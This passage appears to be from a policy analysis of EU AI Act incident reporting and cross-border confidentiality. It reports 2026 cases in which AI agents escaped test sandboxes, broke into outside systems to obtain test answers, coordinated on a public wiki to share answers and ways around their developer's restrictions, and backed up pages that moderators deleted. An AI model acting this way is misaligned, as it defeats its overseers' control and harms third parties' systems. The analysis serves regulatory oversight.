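The AI Office can act without a report from the provider. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the Board, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, and the AI Office must tell the Board what measures it takes. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

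The panel's 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*, a web page from the company FoxxeLabs. They will probably be better at spotting dangerous weaknesses in a model than at discovering incidents, because the evidence of an incident is usually in the private records of the developer and its customers.

Downstream providers, such as the builder of the dosing agent, can themselves file a complaint if they believe the model's developer has broken the Act. EU whistleblower law also protects employees who report violations.

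### Candour and punishment

An honest root cause analysis may give the AI Office the evidence it needs for a fine, because the analysis has to cover safeguards that failed and Article 55 separately obliges developers to reduce systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues tried to reassure companies with a recital in which signatories recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this to the GDPR, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

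The reassurance is fairly weak. It means a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't stop the AI Office from using the facts in the report or bind a court hearing a claim from one of the forty patients.

The Act gives companies a clearer incentive to report their own infringements for AI systems than for models. Under Article 99, authorities setting fines for AI systems consider whether the company itself reported the infringement. That rule also applies to systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 101, which covers models, refers to the gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and commitments under the Code, but not to self-reporting. The Commission could treat self-reporting as part of proportionality, but developers can't count on that.

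As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer expects a fine of €100 million if the AI Office learns of a fault, and another €100 million if the developer has hidden it. Reporting would cost €100 million and silence would cost, on average, €200 million times the chance of discovery, so silence would be cheaper if that chance were below 50%. If the Commission halved the first fine for companies that report, silence would be cheaper only below 25%. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, but the example suggests that complaints, whistleblowers and panel alerts can encourage reporting too, because they make discovery more likely.

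One proposal is a safe harbour modelled on aviation. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. EU aviation law has similar protections for unintentional breaches that authorities learn of only through a report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or very serious negligence. An AI version might spare developers fines for faults they report quickly and fully.

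The main objection to a safe harbour is that it would weaken enforcement. Developers already have to report serious incidents, so a safe harbour would remove the fine where deterrence matters most, and a negligent company could escape punishment by submitting a required report. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect. Aviation's protections largely cover individuals, such as pilots and mechanics. NASA does not regulate the pilots who write to it, whereas the AI Office would receive reports from companies it may have to fine.

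The objection is much weaker for near misses. The AI Office would often never learn of one unless the provider reported it, so it would lose little by agreeing not to impose a fine. For serious incidents, reducing the fine when a provider reports promptly and completely would keep some deterrence. The Commission probably wouldn't need a new law for either policy, because Article 101 lets it decide whether to impose a fine. It already reduces or waives fines for companies that reveal cartels.

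### The staff who would read the reports

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. That would bring the total to about 111, well short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for supervising models by 2030. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 additional staff, which may overlap with those posts.

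Recruitment has been difficult. When the office had about 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that it had not yet hired a head of the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. In the Omnibus, lawmakers called for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but the posts Politis describes are contract positions. The same people must also evaluate models and monitor the Code, so only a few of them could work on incident reports at a time.

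An urgent report could also easily arrive on a Sunday, because the Code sets incident deadlines in days rather than the "business days" it uses elsewhere. The Act's articles on supervising models set no deadline for the AI Office to act on a report, and do not require it to have anyone on duty at night or at weekends. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and illness, which is about a tenth of the safety unit. An on-call rota would cost much less, and would probably be enough for someone to read the report and decide whether a warning could wait until Monday.

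## What was and was not reported in 2026

The duty to report had its first real test in 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered or misused other parties' computer systems. At least three of the six cases below happened while a company was testing its own models. Most of the six fit the Act's four harms poorly, so the duty to report depended largely on "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that the Commission and the Code of Practice added.

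| Incident | Who was affected | Who discovered it | When the public learned | Was the AI Office told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May | RubyGems, a software registry | Independent security researchers | 11 September | No formal report |
| OpenAI agents, from May | DseWiki, a German-language website | Outside researchers, perhaps after OpenAI | 4 September | Sources conflict |
| OpenAI agents, June | An Australian government health portal | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |
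| OpenAI agents, July | Hugging Face, a US company | Hugging Face | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Yes |
| Anthropic model, summer | Three outside organisations | Unclear | By 31 July | Apparently, but perhaps not in a formal report |
| Google model, date unclear | Three companies | Unclear | 18 September | Unknown |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack.

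*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and had tried to cut the models off from the internet. The agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test answers. The attack went undetected for more than a week, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter that is mainly about a different incident.

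Hugging Face may not have been the only victim. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, mentions four other platforms. A regulator deciding whom to warn would want to know which countries those platforms operate in.

OpenAI also told the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch note. An unsigned web article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of incidents before they became public. If the quotation is accurate, the AI Office knew about OpenAI's role before 21 July, and most other governments presumably did not. The quotation doesn't specify when OpenAI recognised its models' involvement or when it filed, so it doesn't establish whether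 the company met the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

### Why the released model mattered

OpenAI has signed the Code, so Measure 9.3 applies to it. An intrusion of this kind at a widely used platform would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI used two models in the test, and the Act may have covered only one of them.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased internal research model. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have invoked Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release, and credibly argued that it had no obligation to the AI Office.

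GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, was a released product available in Europe. DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, pointed this out before enforcement began, and said that Sol's provider therefore had a duty to report serious incidents. Article 2(8) covers testing before release, so it should not cover a test of a model already on the market. Once Sol's involvement triggers the duty, OpenAI has to send the "relevant information", which on Bastians and Herbosch's reading includes what the internal model did.

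OpenAI could still have contested this by arguing that the internal model would have broken into Hugging Face without Sol's help. In that case Sol arguably did not cause the breach, at least under the strict test in the Commission's draft guidance. Measure 9.3 makes that defence harder, because a reasonable suspicion of indirect involvement is enough. OpenAI might also have argued that a version of Sol without its usual filters was not the product it sold. That argument seems weaker, since the duty applies to the model and the filters are largely separate from it.

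The timing of Sol's release could matter more. Arnold and Llerena say that systems not yet available to the public carried out the attack. Unless they meant only the internal model, this seems to conflict with DIGITAL SME's account. If OpenAI released Sol after the test but before the disclosure, Article 2(8) might have excluded both models.

Contrary to Bastians and Herbosch, Küsters thinks in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident likely falls outside the reporting rules because of Article 2(8). MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the EU should update the Act for this reason. It is unclear, for example, how Article 2(8)'s exception for real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed environment and attacks real systems.

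Sol's involvement is a more secure basis for the duty than the real-world testing exception, which would require arguing that a test becomes a real-world test as soon as the model reaches the real world. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, in order to gather reliable data. This describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, and an escape is neither planned nor part of a model's intended purpose. Sol's involvement was also partly luck, because OpenAI could have run the same test with the internal model alone. The next escape may well involve only unreleased models, which are often more capable than released ones and may be run with fewer safeguards.

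### The German-language wiki

In May, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) puts the number of messages at about 18,000. The agents exchanged answers to test questions and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

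Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd came across the messages in late August and published their findings on 4 September. The Next Web credits outsiders with the discovery and concludes that OpenAI's monitoring had missed it. But Seetharaman and Satter's sources told them that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and the researchers saw signs that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site. OpenAI may therefore have known first and not disclosed it, which would matter because the Code's deadlines depend on when the company knew.

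The sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. At a press briefing on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU was "fully aware of the incident" and added, in AFP's account, "We have indeed received an incident report". Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and Euronews (2026) also presented his remarks as meaning that OpenAI had reported the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. It linked this claim to an earlier Euractiv article on Regnier's warning at the 7 September briefing that incident reports are "not just a tick-box".

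All four outlets may therefore be interpreting the same few sentences. Regnier's quoted words do not specify which incident the report was about, and the Commission already had a report on Hugging Face. A single report probably did not cover both events, because an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated and would not have belonged in a Hugging Face report. The context of Regnier's answer supports AFP's and Reuters' interpretation, but Euractiv was in touch with the Commission about OpenAI's reporting that week and may have received clarification. The published statements do not establish which incident Regnier meant.

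If OpenAI did file a report, it may have gone beyond what the Act requires. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that none of the four harms clearly fits, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents' messages on a dormant wiki are far from serious property damage. Whether the Code required a report depends on what the agents did to the website. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called their efforts to tamper with it a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. If Olejnik is right, the event looks more like a cybersecurity breach, though perhaps not a serious one. Otherwise, it was at most a near miss, which OpenAI did not have to report.

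The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives a possible reason for the confusion. OpenAI had handled Hugging Face under the usual procedures for a security incident, but had treated the wiki as "misalignment", in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Euronews says companies must report misalignment under the Act, but neither the Act nor Measure 9.3 lists it as a reason to report on its own. A company that sorts its incidents this way could leave the EU's deadlines out of its procedures for misalignment.

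### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software written in the Ruby language. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and, among other things, tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI responded that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

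This is the only one of the six cases in which the Commission has confirmed that it did not receive a report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but there are also innocent explanations. If the agents looked for a way in, as the researchers say, but never found one, this was a near miss. If OpenAI's account is right, there was hardly an incident. OpenAI might also have learned of the agents' activity only from the researchers, a week before Euractiv's article. A company that is still investigating may not yet have reason to suspect a breach.

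The AI Office could not easily tell from outside which of these explanations was correct. It could ask OpenAI for its records, but the company first decides whether an event is serious enough to report, and the AI Office learned of this one only because outsiders went looking. Hennis notes that the Code already suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories for patterns of use. Such monitoring might have revealed both the wiki messages and the RubyGems activity months earlier.

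### The Australian portal and the other companies

Much less is known about the June breach of the Australian government's health portal. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an article on a website that follows misbehaving AI agents, lists access to a "Medicare portal" among the incidents involving OpenAI's rogue agents. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office.

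The case matters here because the victim was a non-EU government. Measure 9.3 has no geographical limit, so it would probably cover the breach if it was serious. The harms listed in the Act itself would be less likely to cover it. Even if the agents had reached patients' records in Australia, the fundamental-rights category covers only violations of EU obligations, which would rarely protect patients there.

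Anthropic's case resembles Hugging Face more closely. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Euronews report that one of Anthropic's recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission official quoted on 31 July included Anthropic among the companies that had told the Commission about incidents in advance. However, "informed bilaterally", the official's phrase, could mean a phone call, which would not necessarily cover the seven items that the Code requires in an initial report. The legal position also depends on whether Anthropic had released the model before the incident.

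Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) mentions the incident alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. It is also unclear whether Google told the AI Office. Three leading developers reported similar accidents within about two months, so there were probably others.

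### OpenAI's reporting framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. It promised to publish a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of government agencies worldwide. It published the framework on 16 September, along with further examples of misalignment. Euractiv describes the framework as internal and meant to speed up incident reporting.

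This could be an improvement for events such as the wiki takeover, which do little measurable damage but reveal a lot about how the models behave. Before OpenAI published the framework, The Next Web wrote that the main thing to look for was the threshold for reporting misalignment that causes no damage. A low threshold would give outsiders information that the Act does not require anyone to provide.

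The framework does not change OpenAI's obligations to the AI Office, though. A public blog post about a serious incident would not replace a report under Article 55, and a company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes. OpenAI also cannot bind its competitors. More than two months later, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as the ones who decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

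### How the AI Office responded

The AI Office's public response so far has consisted mostly of requests for information. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the August requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other topics, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. On the same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks.

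Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) gave more detail on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, and the AI Office sent its requests because it found these documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a later set. In either case, the AI Office no longer had to settle for what the companies volunteered, as it would have had to in July.

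The AI Office has asked questions despite the dispute over testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU, and Article 55 requires providers to keep those models secure, so the Commission can ask how the companies contain their models without first deciding whether the Act covers the tests. But to fine a company for failing to report an incident, the Commission would have to take a position on Article 2(8), and the company could challenge that position before the EU's Court of Justice.

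In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin as early as December.

### Whether other countries learned through the AI Office

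There is no public evidence that a non-member state learned of any of the six incidents from the AI Office. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists independent researchers, AI companies, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators as the sources from which the public learned of the recent incidents. It does not list regulators that receive mandatory reports. A cybersecurity official in Uruguay, for example, would probably have learned of the Hugging Face incident on 16 July through the same channels as the public.

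The AI Office would have had something to add in only some of these cases. It had no formal report on RubyGems, so it may have known little more than the researchers had published. It had the most to offer on Hugging Face, if it did know of OpenAI's role before 21 July. With even a short alert, it could have told other governments which company to contact while Hugging Face was still publicly describing an unknown attacker. In the Australian portal case, the Office could have helped the Australian government only if OpenAI had notified the Office before the government, or instead of it.

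The AI Office may have warned someone despite the lack of public evidence, because a confidential alert to a foreign regulator, like a confidential report from a company, would probably leave no public trace. The six cases are also a poor sample, because they include only incidents that somebody made public. The table would omit any incident that a company reported properly and nobody leaked, as well as any that a company successfully hid. Four of the six cases involve OpenAI, which may have had more incidents than its competitors or may simply have attracted more scrutiny.

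The cases therefore can't show how often companies comply. OpenAI certainly reported one of the six and, according to the Commission, did not formally report another. It is unclear whether the other four were formally reported, so the total could be anywhere from one to five. The cases do show that at least one major provider used the reporting channel before it faced any risk of a fine, and that the AI Office heard about at least one other incident without a formal report.

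According to Uuk, Virkkunen warned in November that incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur, and said that the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A Commission spokesperson said that its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that month covered where the EU had been affected. The spokesperson did not mention effects in other countries. Unless the companies volunteer that information, the AI Office may not know which foreign governments to warn.

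## When EU law allows incident information to go to non-member states

Suppose the AI Office discovers that a Uruguayan water company uses the same model that caused the chlorine overdose in Portugal. Before warning the Uruguayan government, the Office has to check what EU law lets it disclose. Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to keep much of the developer's incident report confidential. Two of the article's paragraphs may still let information leave the EU, but it is unclear how they relate to each other.

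### What Article 78 protects

Article 78(1) binds the Commission (and so the AI Office), national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. Outside experts who test a model for the Commission have the same duty. All of them must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work, so as to protect in particular:

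- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The business secrets can belong to any person or company. A report on the Portuguese overdose might describe the water company's control network, so the developer's consent would not be enough to share the whole report.

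Article 78 makes an exception for disclosures that the EU's trade secrets directive allows, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest or protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises. The AI Office could argue that preventing a mass poisoning is such an interest. But the exception applies only to business secrets, and it probably benefits mainly whistleblowers and journalists.

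Article 55(3) applies these confidentiality rules to everything the AI Office obtains under Article 55, including serious incident reports. Voluntary reports have much the same protection, because Article 78 covers all information that the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks. If OpenAI did file a report about the German-language wiki, the AI Office would have to protect it even if OpenAI had no duty to file. However, details that the developer has already made public, such as a description of the fault on its blog, are not confidential.

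Article 78(2) allows authorities to request only data strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Deletion could hinder later warnings. If the AI Office closed the Portuguese case and deleted the file, it might have little information to give a Uruguayan official who called a year later about a similar overdose.

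Article 78(3) covers confidential information that national authorities share with each other or with the Commission. The AI Office must consult the authority that supplied the information and the organisation using the system before disclosing it, but only when the information concerns certain systems used by police, border or asylum authorities and disclosure would endanger security. If Portugal told the AI Office about the overdose, Article 78(3) would not give Portugal a veto over a warning to Uruguay. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, is stricter. In the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, confidential information exchanged between authorities can be disclosed only with the prior agreement of the authority that supplied it, whatever the product.

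The Digital Omnibus did not change these rules, but it added a related restriction. The new Article 75a(8), shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, lets the AI Office use information it collects with its new powers over AI *systems* only for the purposes of the Act. The restriction would cover documents from an inspection of a developer's own chatbot, but not incident reports about models. A warning to Uruguay might not count as a purpose of the Act, since Article 1 refers to harmful effects "in the Union". However, Article 78(5) is part of the Act and expressly provides for exchanges with foreign regulators.

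### Whether a warning needs an arrangement

Under Article 78(4), the confidentiality duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 do not affect the authorities' rights or obligations to exchange information and disseminate warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" with which they have concluded confidentiality arrangements. There appears to be no such arrangement with Uruguay, so the AI Office needs to know whether Article 78(4) allows it to warn Uruguay without one.

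The AI Act's wording gives some support for allowing warnings to go to non-member states. Article 78(4) contains no geographical limit, and it refers to cross-border cooperation. The matching clause of the Cyber Resilience Act has no such reference, so the drafters of the AI Act presumably meant it to add something. Article 78(5) doesn't mention warnings, and it says that the Commission "may" exchange confidential information under an arrangement without ruling out other exchanges. It would also be strange if a law meant to protect health required the Commission to stay silent while people drank poisoned water.

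But there are also good arguments that Article 78(5) governs any confidential information that leaves the EU:

- If the AI Office could send the same information to any country by calling it a warning, the conditions in Article 78(5) would be nearly pointless. Courts usually prefer a specific rule over a general one.
- Article 78(4) preserves existing rights to warn but does not create any. The Act's articles on models do not expressly give the AI Office a right to warn foreign governments, so it would have to find one elsewhere.
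- "Cross-border" in EU law often means between member states. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, an online copy of the passage that explains the confidentiality duty, mentions cooperation between authorities at Union and national level but not with third countries.

The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because it affects only warnings that reveal something confidential.

| What the AI Office wants to send | If Article 78(4) covers warnings to third countries | If Article 78(5) governs all confidential information |
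|---|---|---|
| A warning without confidential information | Allowed | Allowed |
| A short warning that reveals a secret | Allowed, if the AI Office has a right to issue it | Allowed only with an arrangement or the owner's consent |
| The full incident report | Probably requires an arrangement | Requires an arrangement |

Sending the full report probably requires an arrangement in either case, because it would be more an exchange of information than a warning. The law seems unsettled on short warnings that reveal a secret, and the EU's courts do not appear to have ruled on them. The argument that Article 78(5) would otherwise be pointless is weaker here, because a two-line warning discloses far less than the exchanges that Article 78(5) permits. The better interpretation therefore seems to be that the law allows such warnings in an emergency, but the AI Office could not be sure that a court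 would agree.

In the Portuguese case, the AI Office could avoid the problem by sending a warning that reveals nothing confidential, such as: "AI agents that read invoices may mistake text in them for instructions. Dose chlorine by hand until you have checked yours." This would be less useful than a warning that named the model, because the Uruguayan authority would have to contact every water company that uses an AI agent. But it may be more useful than a precise warning sent a month later.

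It is also debatable whether the model's name is confidential. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union separately binds EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. The EU's courts decide what this duty covers by asking whether only a few people know the information, whether disclosing it could cause serious harm, and whether the interest in keeping it secret deserves protection. A developer could easily show that few people know about the fault and that publicity would hurt its sales, but it would struggle to show that its interest in hiding a fault that sends people to hospital deserves protection. It would have a much stronger case for keeping the design of its unreleased filter secret.

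If the developer objects to a disclosure, a formal decision could take too long. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out a procedure for such disputes. The Commission can require a company to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a version without them, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't comply. If the Commission still wants to disclose information the company considers secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection, but must wait at least another week before disclosing it. This procedure applies only to proceedings that may lead to a fine, so the AI Office need not follow it for an incident report. Even if the office only used it as a model, it would be too slow for an incident involving contaminated water. A deadline of a few hours would be more sensible.

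### The conditions for sharing confidential information

Besides an arrangement, Article 78(5) requires that the exchange be necessary, though it does not specify for what. Protecting people from the incident or a repeat of it would be an obvious purpose. For that, the Uruguayan authority would need to know which model was involved, what triggers the fault and how to prevent it, but it probably would not need the developer's internal messages. The necessity condition therefore limits how much the AI Office can send as well as when.

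The exchange must also comply with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements. Many of these agreements protect companies' undisclosed information or restrict governments' access to source code. These rules are unlikely to prevent a short alert about a fault, but they could matter if a foreign regulator asked for the code itself.

The arrangement must guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality". "Adequate" suggests that the other country's rules need not be identical to the EU's, and "arrangement" suggests that a full treaty is unnecessary. A purely political declaration probably could not guarantee confidentiality, because a regulator that promised secrecy in one might still have to release the information under its own country's laws. The Commission would probably want to know who can read the information, what they may use it for, whether they may pass it on, and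 what happens if a court or parliament demands it.

The article allows multilateral arrangements, so it doesn't require a separate negotiation with every country. The EU could also prepare a standard text, as it has for national regulators of crypto-assets. Their template for agreements with foreign supervisors appears in Springlex (2025), an online copy of the relevant regulation.

### Whether safety institutes count as regulators

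Article 78(5) also requires the recipient to be a regulatory authority, a term the Act does not define. This is a problem because many of the AI Office's natural counterparts are government institutes that test advanced models but do not regulate them.

The best known, the UK's AI Security Institute, is not a regulator in the ordinary sense of the word. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief on cooperation between the institute and the AI Office, found that of the two, only the AI Office monitors the application of rules and investigates possible infringements.

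The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation seems to face the same difficulty. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and measurement methods and has traditionally called itself a non-regulatory agency.

The wording of the Cyber Resilience Act strengthens the case against both institutes. That law, adopted in the same year as the AI Act, allows exchanges with "relevant authorities" of third countries, so lawmakers evidently knew how to write a broader clause than Article 78, which refers to "regulatory authorities". But they may not have intended the difference. The EU's medical device rules also refer to "regulatory authorities", and whoever drafted Article 78 may have copied the phrase from that field, where the foreign counterparts are all regulators.

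One could also interpret the phrase by its purpose. Article 78(5) exists to keep secrets safe after they leave the EU, and a testing institute that handles companies' unreleased models every week may do this better than a small regulator. On that reading, the institute should qualify if it performs a public task related to AI safety and has accepted binding secrecy rules. This argument is reasonable, but the literal text would support a developer that wanted to block an exchange.

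The Commission could reduce the risk by concluding the arrangement with a body that is clearly a regulator. Article 78(5) does not require the foreign authority to regulate AI, so a water regulator in Uruguay would qualify more easily than the British institute. California's Office of Emergency Services is another possibility, because it receives the incident reports that developers must file under state law, though it is unclear whether a state agency counts as an authority of a third country. LawAI's list of the bodies with which California may share its reports includes the federal government and state agencies but not foreign governments, so the exchange might also be one-sided.

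Limiting exchanges to regulators could keep information from the people who need it most. When OpenAI's agents breached the Australian government's health portal, the portal's operators and Australia's cybersecurity agency were probably best placed to respond. If the AI Office had sent confidential details to an Australian regulator, that regulator would have needed permission to pass them on.

### The search for an existing arrangement

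No confidentiality arrangement for AI incidents under Article 78(5) appears to be public, but the EU has several looser agreements on AI.

The closest the EU has come to a confidentiality arrangement is its agreement with Singapore. The European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) announced an "administrative arrangement" between the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, covering information exchange, joint testing, evaluation tools and standards for general-purpose AI. The announcement does not mention incident reports or confidentiality. The head of the Commission department that contains the AI Office signed for the EU, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and the European Union agree to strengthen collaboration on AI safety*. This suggests that a confidentiality arrangement might not need ministers or a treaty either. But Singapore's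 institute might not count as a regulatory authority.

In the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), Canada and the EU agreed to deepen contacts between the AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and left open the possibility of more detailed cooperation later. They also signed a memorandum on AI that covers standards, regulation, skills and research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025). Sharing information about regulation is quite different from sharing a company's account of an incident.

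Cooperation with the UK on AI is at an even earlier stage. EU and UK leaders met in Brussels on 20 November 2026. Three days later, Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reported on plans for a partnership that would include AI and cybersecurity. A confidentiality arrangement would fit well into it, but there is no sign yet that the plans include one.

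In early 2023, the EU and the US signed an agreement on "AI for the public good" that was mainly about joint research (IET, *US and EU officials sign ambitious AI agreement*). As of March 2025, the AI Office had dealt with its American counterpart mostly through "technical dialogues" and an international network of safety institutes, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena still described a transatlantic system for sharing incident information as something governments had yet to build.

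It is less clear whether the EU has any relevant arrangement with Japan or South Korea. There could also be unpublished arrangements with any of these countries, since Article 78(5) doesn't require the Commission to announce them.

The AI Office has working relationships with foreign institutes. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the Office was one of three network members that ran the tests of AI agents' cybersecurity skills. Its staff therefore probably know whom to call in several countries, though they may still have to be vague about what they say.

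Countries outside the EU can share incident information faster because Article 78 does not apply to them. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the British and Canadian governments would share more information about the risks of advanced AI. If a developer told the UK's AI Security Institute about an incident, Canada might hear of it sooner than if the developer had told only the AI Office.

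### Personal data, classified information and public access

An alert that complies with Article 78 must also comply with EU data protection law if it contains personal data, under Article 2(7) of the AI Act. The Commission can send such data to a third country if the EU has recognised that country's data protection as adequate, if other safeguards are in place, or in a few exceptional cases, such as important reasons of public interest. Uruguay, the UK, Japan and South Korea all have this recognition. It covers people's data, not companies' secrets, so it does not replace a confidentiality arrangement. The Uruguayan water company, for example, doesn't need to know who went to hospital in Portugal, so the AI Office could usually avoid the data protection issue by leaving out names.

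A company's incident report is not normally classified, but it could become classified if a government added intelligence about a foreign attacker. The EU generally shares classified information only with states that have signed a security agreement with it, and only if the authority that classified the information agrees. It has agreements with the US and the UK, among others. These do not automatically cover unclassified trade secrets, so the EU may have a clearer procedure for sending the US a classified intelligence assessment than for sending it an ordinary incident report.

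Anyone living in the EU can also ask the Commission for its documents, including alerts it has sent abroad. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, investigations, public security or international relations. In the first two cases, it must still release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Requests take too long to serve as a warning system, because the Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend the deadline. But officials should write each alert assuming that a journalist may request it later.

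### The case for sharing with the United States

Arnold and Llerena argue that the EU and the US should conclude a confidentiality arrangement, because the AI Office will receive information that could help protect the American public and computer systems. Most of the cost comes from writing a report, so sharing it with another competent government brings more benefit for little extra money. They also say that US state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. In such a case, the AI Office might have a report that no American authority could have demanded.

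Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could ask them about an incident directly, but only if it knew there had been one. Even a brief alert that a company had reported a serious incident would solve this problem, because the US government could then get the details from the company. So the AI Office may not need to send American officials much confidential information. A small country has less influence over an American developer and might depend more on what the AI Office is willing to share.

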